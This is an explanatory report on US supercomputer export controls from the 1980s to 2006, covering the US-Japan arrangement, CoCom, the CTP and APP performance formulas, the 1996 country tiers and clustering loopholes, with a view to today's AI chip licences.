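# Safeguard Conditions on US Supercomputer Exports in the 1980s and 1990s, and What They Suggest for AI Chips

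## Why the United States restricted supercomputer exports

A supercomputer, or high-performance computer (HPC), runs large scientific calculations far faster than the ordinary commercial computers of its day. From the mid-1980s, the United States required its manufacturers to get government permission before selling one to most foreign buyers. Where officials distrusted the buyer or its country, they refused permission or set security conditions on who could use the machine and what could run on it. They were most concerned about nuclear weapons. This history is being discussed again because some US licences for advanced AI chips now carry similar conditions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), licensees selling to China must document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote use by third parties. In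 *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare the Cold War controls on technology for the Soviet Union with today's controls on China, and expect today's to be harder to sustain.

### A few hundred large machines

There were few supercomputers in the 1980s, and American companies made most of them. A panel of the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering and Technology (FCCSET), which studied the industry from 1982, found it small and named only two American producers, Cray Research and Control Data, the company from which Cray had split off in 1972. Japanese competition arrived soon after. The mid-1980s market survey *Supercomputers hit their stride* lists Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC as makers, with NEC holding orders for five systems. Late in the decade, Time's *Fast and Smart* put Cray's share of all supercomputers sold at 60% and Control Data's, the next largest,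 at 12.7%. Its count of 178 installed Cray machines implies a world total of about 300.

Supercomputers were few enough for officials to track. In August 1985 officials counted 109 American-made supercomputers in the world outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States, according to a declassified State Department file, *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985). A Cray was also hard to acquire and run in secret, because the buyer had to do it without Cray's help. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, credits the early success of the controls to the machines' bulk, their small number and the prolonged support that customers needed from the vendor.

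Johnston dates the trouble to the late 1980s, when manufacturers found other ways to reach supercomputer speeds. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) of the Congressional Research Service, describes one of them. By the 1990s, commercial users were linking several ordinary computers so that each worked on part of a problem at the same time.

### Licences, dual-use goods and the agencies that decided

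An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The exporter tells the licensing agency what the item is, who will ultimately use it (the end user) and for what purpose (the end use). Officials can approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions that let them approve a sale they would otherwise refuse. For supercomputers, these conditions were a safeguard plan, a set of security rules that the buyer accepted along with the machine.

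US law lets the president require export licences for items that raise national security or foreign policy concerns, and drop the requirement when those concerns change, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, add short supply at home as a much less important ground.

Supercomputers are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A machine that forecasts the weather or helps design a car can also simulate a nuclear explosion, and officials cannot tell by inspecting the hardware which use a buyer intends. Licensing officers therefore have to judge the buyer as well as the product. They worry about diversion, in which an exported item reaches a user or is put to a use other than the one declared.

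The Commerce Department issued the licences through its export bureau, but other agencies helped decide. Under the system that began in 1984, Commerce headed a Supercomputer Interagency Working Group, which, according to Johnston, worked through informal guidelines and negotiations with the manufacturers. The Defense Department weighed the military risk. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, knew how bomb designers used computers. The State Department led the dealings with allies, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate body, also had a say in the policy. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the National Science Foundation sent representatives when a senior group met at the State Department in August 1985 to discuss foreign scientists' use of supercomputers inside the United States. In 1997 Congress wrote part of this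 arrangement into law. For certain sales, McLoughlin and Fergusson explain, an objection within ten days from the secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy made a licence compulsory.

US agencies disagreed about how much supercomputers mattered to the military. In its comments on a 1998 GAO report, the Commerce Department argued that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that many military applications ran satisfactorily on low-level technology that nobody could control. GAO asked for the research behind this argument, and Commerce provided one Stanford study from 1995. GAO responded by citing the Defense Department's list of critical technologies, which classes high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare and for weapons of mass destruction.

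Commerce also held that a control works only above the level of "foreign availability", the performance that a buyer can get freely from other countries. The arms control agency told GAO that this was Commerce's position and not the whole government's; in its view foreign availability was hard to determine, and the United States helped to create it by exporting computers and parts. On the facts of the market GAO's findings favoured control. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in countries such as Russia, China and India, and GAO concluded that those countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. (MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, is the unit of calculated speed in the export rules.)

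### What computing adds to a nuclear weapons programme

Weapon designers use computer programs, called codes, to simulate how the materials in a device behave as it detonates. They compare the results with measurements from real tests, and when the two agree, they have some confidence in what the code predicts for a modified design. Without test data, they have little to check the code against.

In December 1997, the House Committee on National Security asked for an assessment of the risk in selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to the more sensitive countries. The Energy Department's study of June 1998 concluded that a computer's value to a weapons programme depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the availability of good and relevant test data. GAO gives the fullest public account of the study.

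Different countries therefore stood to gain very different amounts. An emerging nuclear state would probably manage only rudimentary weapons, for which a personal computer is adequate. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. India and Pakistan had both set off nuclear devices in May 1998, a month before the study appeared, and the department thought that data from those tests might let them make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia had less to gain because it had a long record of testing, although faster computers could add to its confidence that its stockpile was reliable. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. It had far fewer test results than Russia, and under a ban it would have to rely on simulation for much of what it had previously learned from explosions. McLoughlin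 and Fergusson cite a proliferation expert's view that faster computers could help China build smaller and more efficient warheads, several of which could fit on one missile.

On this evidence, refusing a licence would not have kept any country from building a first bomb. It might have slowed the step from a crude weapon to a compact one, and it might have forced a government to test, which is hard to hide. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that a country that already has test data can use computing to reduce or even eliminate further tests, and so conceal its progress. Johnston quotes a similar warning from 1989 by Senator John Glenn, a leading advocate of tight controls, that nations could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding, or even assembling, a single device.

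The Energy Department's study came fourteen years after the controls began and more than two years after the government had greatly loosened them. Defense officials told GAO that nobody had assessed the threat from particular countries when the administration decided to loosen the controls in 1995. Apart from nuclear weapons, officials still had no information in 1998 on how specific countries would use the machines to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons.

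A Stanford study of the same year, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, sets out the "basic premises" of any such control. Some military problems must be much harder to solve without high-performance computing, some countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems, and the machines must have features that make control workable. The Energy Department's findings support the first two premises for China but support them much less for a newcomer with no test data.

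### CoCom and the arrangement with Japan

The supercomputer controls were first aimed at the Soviet bloc. Since 1949, the United States and its allies had coordinated an embargo on militarily useful technology through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. According to the National Academies, its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland, and it kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use goods. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno call it a gentlemen's agreement, kept informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Each member carried out CoCom's decisions through its own national policy, but the other members could block an export it wanted to make.

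Some restricted technology reached the Soviet Union despite the embargo. In 1987 American analysts discovered unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machinery for making them. Lind and Mastanduno think it plausible that the controls helped the West keep its technical lead, but they find the effect hard to separate from the Soviet economy's failure to absorb the technology it acquired.

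The United States restricted computer exports before the supercomputer arrangement existed. In the mid-1970s, about when Cray released its first product, the president reviewed the limit on how powerful a computer Communist countries could buy under an "easy access" procedure. He decided to raise it in a White House memorandum titled *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*. Such limits applied only to computers that crossed the border, so they did not cover a Soviet scientist using a Cray in a third country.

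That gap led to the 1984 arrangement. On 16 March 1984 a senior interagency group in Washington decided to approach Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. The group thought it futile to keep the machines out of the Soviet bloc if the bloc's scientists could go abroad and learn from them, or even run military programs on them. Japan was receptive. The previous December, the CIA's *Japan* (1983) had reported a major shift in Japanese policy towards limiting Soviet and East European access to advanced technology. The two governments agreed to put a "no access" clause in every foreign sale, barring nationals of countries under CoCom embargo from access to the machine. The clause also covered Chinese nationals. West Germany had joined by August 1985, and the participants kept the arrangement secret.

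William Schneider, the under secretary of state who chaired the interagency group, explained the reasoning that month in the State Department file. He said the embargoed countries should get neither a supercomputer nor the technology to produce one, and their citizens should not use Western machines for military or intelligence work that a lesser computer could not handle. He reported broad agreement that these citizens would be unlikely to misuse an American machine if they believed someone was monitoring their work, but might take the risk otherwise.

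The United States had no such rule at home, which embarrassed its negotiators. Japan had already refused about three dozen visas under the arrangement, while scientists from embargoed countries had used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours. At a meeting on 12 August 1985, most agencies backed a flat ban for government-owned machines. The Energy Department and the White House science office did not, saying that nobody had briefed them on the threat. For university and private centres, the group considered voluntary measures such as locked facilities, passwords for every user and usage controls. The National Science Foundation accepted nearly all of these but objected that there were too many remote terminals to secure every one.

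Later accounts give the 1984 arrangement a different purpose, nuclear non-proliferation. McLoughlin and Fergusson call it the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputer exports for that purpose. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, likewise describes cooperation since 1984 to deny the machines to would-be nuclear states. The 1985 papers are better evidence of the original aim because the officials who negotiated the arrangement wrote them. All three goals that Schneider listed concern countries under CoCom embargo. One of his fears was that existing adversaries would use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons.

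### From the Soviet bloc to nuclear proliferation

As the Cold War ended, the emphasis shifted towards weapons proliferation. In 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required exporters to apply for a licence whenever the Commerce Department gave notice that a buyer might want an item for weapons of mass destruction or missiles. Concern grew after the Gulf War of 1991, when secret weapons programmes were discovered in Iraq. That June, in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, Fitzwater (1991) restated the purpose of the arrangement between the United States and Japan, announcing that both governments considered supercomputers strategic "particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles". Sales to many friendly countries would become simpler, but sales to countries of concern,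 such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would require strict safeguards and consultation between the two governments before each sale.

The new targets called for a different kind of control. CoCom's members could simply refuse to sell to a hostile bloc. India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the treaty, belonged to no such bloc and had civilian uses for fast computers, so selling to them under conditions became a natural compromise. Russia also began to look like a possible customer. In 1991 the American and Russian academies of sciences jointly urged looser computer controls and proposed that US officials monitor detailed usage logs from the machines Russia bought, as Johnston recounts. In 1994 the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory that later obtained American computers, co-wrote a paper on how far governments could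 still control such machines (Goodman, Levin and colleagues 1994, in *High-Performance Computing*).

CoCom disbanded in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, names no target countries and lets each member make its own licensing decisions. The US agreement with Japan survived, but the two governments disagreed over how far to loosen controls. In 1993 the United States raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without waiting for Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500. By the summer of 1995, according to the Wisconsin Project, the State Department was proposing to end the agreement unless Japan accepted looser controls.

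## How a computer's performance was rated

To find out whether a sale needed a licence, an exporter first had to rate the computer's performance with a single number. From August 1991 to April 2006 that number was the composite theoretical performance (CTP), a peak speed in MTOPS. The exporter calculated it from the manufacturer's data, without running a test program, using a formula in the technical note to *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001). Other governments used the same formula. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, from its December 1998 control list, contains the same note with the same coefficients.

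### Rating a single processor

The calculation starts from the "computing element", typically the part of a processor that does arithmetic. One chip can contain several. If a chip adds and multiplies in the same clock cycle, the exporter counts the adder and the multiplier as two elements.

Each element first gets a rate, R, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point arithmetic, which most scientific programs use, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that an addition or a multiplication takes, whichever is faster. For fixed-point arithmetic, which handles whole numbers, R is 1 divided by three times the addition time. Many processors deliver a result every cycle, although each result takes several cycles to produce. For these processors, R is based on the time between results.

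The exporter then adjusts R for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number the element handles. This gives the element's theoretical performance, TP:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The bracketed term equals 1 at 64 bits and two-thirds at 32 bits. An element that supports several word lengths, or both kinds of arithmetic, is rated at its highest TP.

A hypothetical processor with a 100 MHz clock has a cycle time of 0.01 microseconds. If it performs one 64-bit floating-point addition per cycle, its floating-point rate is 1/0.01 = 100, which the word-length factor leaves unchanged. If it also performs one fixed-point addition per cycle, its fixed-point rate is 1/(3 × 0.01), or about 33. The rating uses the higher figure, so the processor is rated at 100 MTOPS.

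### Adding processors together

For a machine with several elements, the exporter ranks them from fastest to slowest and adds them with coefficients:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Only the first element counts in full. If the elements share memory, every later coefficient is 0.75. If each has its own memory and they exchange data over purpose-built channels, the coefficient depends on the element's place in the order:

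| Element | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| 257th onwards | 0.30 × k |

The factor k is the data rate of the element's channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, up to a maximum of 1. It does not apply to elements 2 to 12 if they rate above 50 MTOPS each. In a machine built from groups that share memory internally, the exporter rates each group first and then combines the groups as if each were an element, although the coefficient still depends on the number of elements.

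The total is lower than a plain sum because processors working together lose time waiting for shared memory or for each other's results, and keeping them all busy gets harder as their number grows. The note also had a more lenient formula for small machines whose processors took turns using a single channel to memory. This formula applied only up to 194 MTOPS, just under the threshold of 195 that the Commerce Department began using in 1992 to class machines as high-performance computers, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

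For example, a shared-memory computer with six boards, each carrying one 400-MTOPS element, has a CTP of 400 + 5 × 0.75 × 400 = 1,900 MTOPS. The plain sum of the elements' ratings is 2,400 MTOPS.

For a cluster, take 100 of the 100-MTOPS processors from the first example, each in its own computer with its own memory. The rating then depends almost entirely on the wiring:

| How the 100 computers are connected | CTP (MTOPS) |
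|---|---|
| Purpose-built channels, 20 megabytes per second or faster | 5,965 |
| Purpose-built channels, 10 megabytes per second | 3,445 |
| An ordinary local network | 100 |

The plain sum would be 10,000. The last row follows from the note's rule against adding up the ratings of computers joined by local or wide area networks, or by any connection that software provides. Such a cluster was rated no higher than its fastest computer.

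The discount could also be small, as one commercial server shows. McLoughlin and Fergusson put one Intel Itanium chip at 6,500 MTOPS and a popular 32-processor server at 190,000, against a plain sum of 208,000. The formula gives a similar figure if each chip is treated as four equal elements of 2,000 MTOPS, with every element after the first multiplied by 0.75. One chip then rates 2,000 + 3 × 1,500 = 6,500, and 32 such chips sharing memory, with 128 elements in all, rate 2,000 + 127 × 1,500 = 192,500. Applying the 0.75 coefficient to whole chips instead would give only about 158,000.

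### Upgrades after the sale

The six-board machine, rated at 1,900 MTOPS, falls just below 2,000, the limit that mattered for much of the 1990s. Adding a seventh board raises its rating by 300, to 2,200. The board alone is rated at only 400, so a rule applied to each shipment separately would have allowed both the machine and the board to be exported.

To deal with this, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, barred exporters from using the standing permission for mid-range computers to ship items they knew would raise a machine's CTP above the limit for its destination. Whether a board was controlled also depended on what it could become part of. Boards that could not exceed 2,000 MTOPS when combined needed no licence for most countries. The 2001 control list likewise exempted boards made for a product family whose largest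 configuration stayed within the limit. Spare boards for the invented machine would have been exempt if the manufacturer had left room for only six, but controlled if the cabinet had space for twelve.

These rules applied to the seller. A buyer with two of the six-board machines could move a board from one to the other, making one machine of 2,200 MTOPS and another of 1,600, even though nobody had exported a machine above the limit.

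Some hardware made this kind of recombination very easy. Goodman and colleagues described the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in links for connecting it to other transputers. Up to 32 fitted on a workstation board, and the same software ran unchanged on one transputer or a network of them. Engineers could easily connect several hundred. As a safeguard, Goodman and colleagues suggested that manufacturers could end the links on each board before they reached its edge connector, so that transputers could work together only with others on the same board.

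Under later official guidance, applicants had to rate the whole system as upgraded. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, written after the bureau took that name in 2002, gives the example of a buyer who has a 69,000 MTOPS system and wants to add 140,000 MTOPS. The exporter must list 209,000 MTOPS on the application and describe the old system, including its type, clock speed and number of processors. This applies whether the old system was exported with or without a licence.

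The figure of 209,000 simply adds the old and new portions, but according to the same guidance, a system's CTP is not always the sum of its parts. If the two portions kept separate memories, the formula would give at most 140,000 + 0.75 × 69,000 = 191,750. An exporter near a limit therefore had to know both how much new equipment the customer was buying and how the customer would connect it.

By 2006, manufacturers also sold some computers with extra speed built in, which customers could pay to have turned on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), written for the measure that replaced CTP, advises exporters to rate such a machine as shipped and recalculate when the manufacturer boosts it, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent can do so.

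### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

Ordinary networks were a bigger problem than upgrades, because a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster from computers that needed no licence. In May 1999 a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. Even after the August 2000 increase, the limit for countries such as Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS. Because buyers could build such clusters, GAO concluded in December 2000 that the system of controlling individual machines was ineffective.

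Knowledge of how to build clusters was as widespread as the parts. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that people in China and India could build them. One Indian facility advertised its own cluster design while it was on the US list of foreign users considered an unacceptable diversion risk. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking lower-end machines to gain speed.

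A cluster of 70,000 MTOPS was less capable than a supercomputer with that rating. The Los Alamos officials stressed that clusters are harder to operate than to build. A working centre has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between processors, disks and archives, and without a vendor's software its staff must do much of this by hand. The gap in the controls was real, but comparing 70,000 with 28,000 overstates it. The official formula would also not have produced the 70,000 figure, because exporters were not supposed to add up the ratings of networked machines.

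### What the number left out

CTP measured how fast the arithmetic units could run if nothing held them up. The formula left out the amount of memory, the disks and the processors that ran the disks. It counted the connections between processors only through the factor k, which stopped rising at 20 megabytes per second, so a channel fifty times faster earned no more credit. The control list covered very fast external connections separately, with a threshold of 80 megabytes per second in the Wassenaar list of 1998 and 1.25 gigabytes per second in the American list of 2001.

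Software did not count toward a computer's rating, although it could decide whether a parallel machine was of any use. Goodman and colleagues judged, for example, that the hardware of Intel's iPSC/860, a 1990 parallel computer built mostly from commercial parts, was "all but useless" without the company's own operating system, file system and resource manager. Intel had spent hundreds of man-years on ways to manage the machine's resources and use its power. Compilers, the programs that translate a scientist's code into machine instructions, also matter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, compiler efficiency and software tuning can in some cases double an application's performance.

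Officials left these things out on purpose. According to the guide, an export rating must be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it must give one number for each computer. A benchmark test would have been more realistic, but its result would have varied with the program and the skill of whoever tuned it. For CTP, an official could often rely on the sales literature. If a manufacturer's brochure advertised parallel operation, the exporter had to assume it.

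The ranking was simple, but it became inaccurate as computers changed. A Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for control, and by 2000 government experts and industry representatives were telling GAO that it was outdated and invalid. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, several times the threshold for a supercomputer ten years earlier.

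Part of that rise came from the formula. Ordinary microprocessors had acquired multimedia instructions that perform several operations on short numbers at once. If the hypothetical 100-MTOPS processor could also do two 32-bit additions per cycle, it would perform 200 million of them per second, which the word-length factor of two-thirds would reduce to 133 MTOPS. The exporter would have to use 133 as the rating, even though the chip would be no faster at 64-bit arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) estimated that short-word operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two. The calculation had also become so complex that it sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

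### The change of metric in 2006

From 1999, officials and industry considered several replacements for CTP. One was to count processors, and others would have added memory or interconnect speed to the formula. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all of them were hard to define or needed even more confidential data than CTP did. None of the three alternatives that Commerce's advisory committee had examined by 2000 would have solved the clustering problem.

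In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a different measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the Wassenaar members accepted it that December. It took effect in the United States on 24 April 2006. APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by a weight and adds the results, with no discount for additional processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

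The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor, the type that made Cray famous, applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. On many scientific problems, it comes closer to its peak speed than an ordinary (scalar) processor does. The definition requires at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers of at least 64 numbers each, which excluded the multimedia extensions in ordinary chips. The bureau called 0.3 a rough approximation of the relative performance it had observed.

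The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide gives worked examples. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 GHz delivers two results per cycle, or 0.0052 teraflops, and rates 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. The Cray XT3 connects such processors through Cray's own network, so the exporter adds up their ratings, and 1,024 of them rate about 1.6 WT. If the same number of processors are in four-processor servers on an Ethernet network, the entire cluster rates 0.00624 WT, the figure for one server. The XT3's rating was more than twice the new control level of 0.75 WT. The cluster would stay far below that level at any size, because adding more of these servers would not raise its rating.

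APP kept CTP's exemption for industry-standard networks, which covered faster products such as InfiniBand and Myrinet as well as Ethernet. The government did not try to control clusters built with these networks. To explain the 0.75 WT level, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to Chinese commodity clusters that were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. It described the remaining targets, vector machines and proprietary systems, as a "controllable class". APP ranked those machines more sensibly than CTP had, but a low APP rating did not show that a buyer lacked computing power. The Bureau's *Commerce Control List* (2012) still used APP.

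## Which exports needed a licence

After rating a computer, an exporter compared the rating with a threshold in the regulations. The threshold depended on the destination and, from 1996, also on the buyer. Commerce raised the threshold so often that a computer which a Chinese university could buy only under safeguards in 1995 might have needed no licence in 1996.

### The thresholds, 1984 to 2002

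The arrangement with Japan had no published threshold for its first seven years. The two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers and controlled any new model that exceeded 100 megaflops (million floating-point operations per second). *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), reports that manufacturers came to see the Commerce Department's informal decisions as arbitrary and felt that Japanese producers faced looser standards. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 required the department to publish a definition.

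The table lists the levels that followed. From 1994 on, the dates are those on which the rules took effect.

| Date | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | 160 megaflops | Proposed definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 megaflops | Revised proposal, with safeguards varying by country |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan; published February 1992 |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | American negotiating aim |
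| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | Tier 2: 10,000. Tier 3: 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Licence needed above this level |
| August 1999 | Tier 2: 20,000. Tier 3: 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Same |
| March 2000 | Tier 2: 33,000. Tier 3: 20,000 civilian; 12,500 military from August 2000 | Same |
| October 2000 | Tier 2: 45,000. Tier 3: 28,000 | Same |
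| January 2001 | Tier 2 abolished. Tier 3: 85,000 | Same |
| March 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | Same |

The 1988 and 1990 thresholds were only proposals. According to Goodman and colleagues, the trade act only called for a definition, and that December Commerce proposed 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1. Johnston writes instead that the act itself contained this threshold. Before Commerce settled on a final version, the United States and Japan renegotiated their arrangement and agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS (one MTOPS is roughly equivalent to one megaflop).

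Commerce next raised the threshold in February 1994, to 1,500 MTOPS. In September 1993 an interdepartmental committee on trade promotion had proposed that the United States negotiate with Japan for a threshold of 2,000, but by December the negotiators had agreed on 1,500. Commerce noted in its rule that the United States "continues to seek" 2,000. The United States therefore did not apply the higher level on its own in 1993, as some accounts say. Johnston writes that the Clinton administration raised the threshold to 2,000 that autumn, while other sources give 1,500. He credits lobbying by the arms control agency for the lower figure. The rule mentions only the agreement with Japan, though both may have played a part.

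Until 1996 these thresholds determined which sales came under the special supercomputer rules. An exporter could still need an ordinary licence for a much slower machine. Under the 1994 rule, for example, a computer exported to China needed one if it exceeded 260 MTOPS.

### The four tiers

President Clinton announced a new system in October 1995, and it took effect on 22 January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration deleted the word "supercomputer" from the regulations and put every country into one of four computer tiers. The country counts below come from GAO.

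| Tier | Countries | Licence needed in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | None |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 or 7,000 MTOPS, depending on the buyer |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtually all computers; applications generally refused |

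Officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria: weapons programmes and other security concerns, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of the country's own export controls, relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and past licensing decisions. Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland moved to tier 1 in 1999, and Argentina followed in 2000.

Exporters could make sales below the limits under a standing permission, without applying for a licence, but the permission carried conditions. Nationals of tier 4 countries could not use the machine, either in person or by running programs on it, although some commercial buyers, such as banks, only had to keep them from programming it. The buyer could not resell the machine without authorisation. The exporter had to record the date, recipient, intended use, value and CTP of every machine of 2,000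 MTOPS or more.

### Tier 3 and the duty to judge the buyer

The 1996 rule set two limits for tier 3. Exports to military buyers, and to buyers involved with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS. The limit for all other buyers was 7,000 MTOPS.

Consider three invented machines and two invented buyers in Russia, a civilian research institute and a nuclear weapons laboratory:

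| Machine | Civilian institute | Weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 MTOPS | No licence | No licence under the tier rule |
| 4,500 MTOPS | No licence | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| 9,000 MTOPS | Licence, generally approved | Licence, with case-by-case review |

Separate controls on weapons proliferation let the government block the export of a computer of any speed, so the laboratory might not get even the slowest machine freely. Officials reviewed each case, considering the buyer's part in weapons activities, the importing country's involvement in proliferation, its ties to other countries of concern, and whether the machine would serve one purpose or several.

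Whether the 4,500-MTOPS machine needed a licence depended on who the buyer was, and the exporter had to find that out. If the company mistook the laboratory for a civilian institute, it would ship the machine without applying for a licence, and no official would examine the sale beforehand. The company could not tell from an institute's name or stated purpose whether it also did weapons work.

Commerce published a guide to warning signs and urged companies to call when in doubt so officials could research the buyer. But GAO reported that some industry and government officials thought companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, above all China. Sometimes only the US government had that information. Companies also had a commercial reason not to investigate buyers too closely, since the standing permission excluded sales to "known" military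 and weapons users. According to Johnston, Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, told a congressional inquiry that the result was a "dishonor system" in which exporters profited by closing their eyes.

The exporters' records did not fully make up for the lack of advance review. GAO found that one company reported a single intermediary although it used several resellers, which sold machines to customers the company did not know. Another submitted statements from its resellers rather than from the users, and listed the purpose of several machines as "resale". A third required its resellers by contract to identify the final user, so better records were possible.

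The government now reviewed far fewer sales in advance. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, while exports rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole change. Tier 3 countries received only 220 of the 3,967 machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997, but these included 77 for China and 19 for India, all without individual licences. Congress restored some advance review in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.

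### A Cray for a closed site in Israel

The 1996 changes also affected sales that still needed a licence. Cray Research had applied to sell a 2,625-MTOPS computer to Israel's Ministry of Defense. According to the Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, the intelligence services would use the machine to make and break codes. It was meant for a secret site closed to American personnel.

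In October 1995 experts from five federal agencies voted the application down. They worried that Israel could use the machine to design nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and that nobody would be able to check. A Cray official said the computer "was going into a black hole". An official familiar with the case told the Risk Report that the policy was to refuse a licence if a sale to a proliferating country was not part of a government-to-government programme and the United States could not safeguard the machine.

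After the rules changed, the United States approved the sale of the same machine to the same closed site. The Risk Report explains that computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as supercomputers and so no longer needed a security plan. The regulation in fact abolished the supercomputer category altogether and left safeguards to the government's discretion. GAO's summary mentions additional safeguards for tier 3 only above 10,000 MTOPS. Cray still needed a licence because the buyer was military and the machine exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, but safeguards were no longer mandatory, so the earlier reason for refusing the sale no longer applied.

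The account relies on unnamed officials and was published by the Wisconsin Project, which opposed the relaxation, but its explanation fits the text of the rules. The Risk Report adds that the ministry wanted to bring a Digital Equipment computer to the secret site and upgrade it from 1,335 to 2,596 MTOPS. Experts had opposed the original export of that machine too, but more senior officials overruled them in May 1995.

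A higher threshold could also lift the safeguards on a machine already delivered. A provision of the February 1994 rule freed exporters and foreign buyers from their licence conditions once the same item could be exported without an individual licence. They remained liable for earlier violations, and the general limits on resale and weapons use still applied. Read together with the 1996 rule, this provision would have released a Chinese university from a safeguard plan it had accepted in 1995 for a 5,000-MTOPS computer.

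### The case for higher limits

Manufacturers had wanted higher limits for years. By 1993 the fastest workstations exceeded 195 MTOPS, so their makers were subject to rules written for Cray supercomputers. Johnston cites an estimate by the Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the controls that remained after the 1993 reforms.

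The analytical case came from the 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues, who had about three months to complete it before talks with Japan. They looked for a range in which a threshold made sense. The lower bound was the performance that governments could no longer keep from spreading. The upper bound was the performance needed for the least demanding of the important military uses above that level, since a higher threshold would allow the computers needed for those uses to be exported without a licence. If no such range existed, the policy was no longer justified.

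To estimate the lower bound, they considered a computer's power and size, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, and how many the makers had sold and through how many channels. They allowed up to two years after a model's introduction for its market to mature. After that, according to GAO's summary of the argument, owners would be replacing their machines and the original vendor might not know where the old ones had gone. On this basis they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

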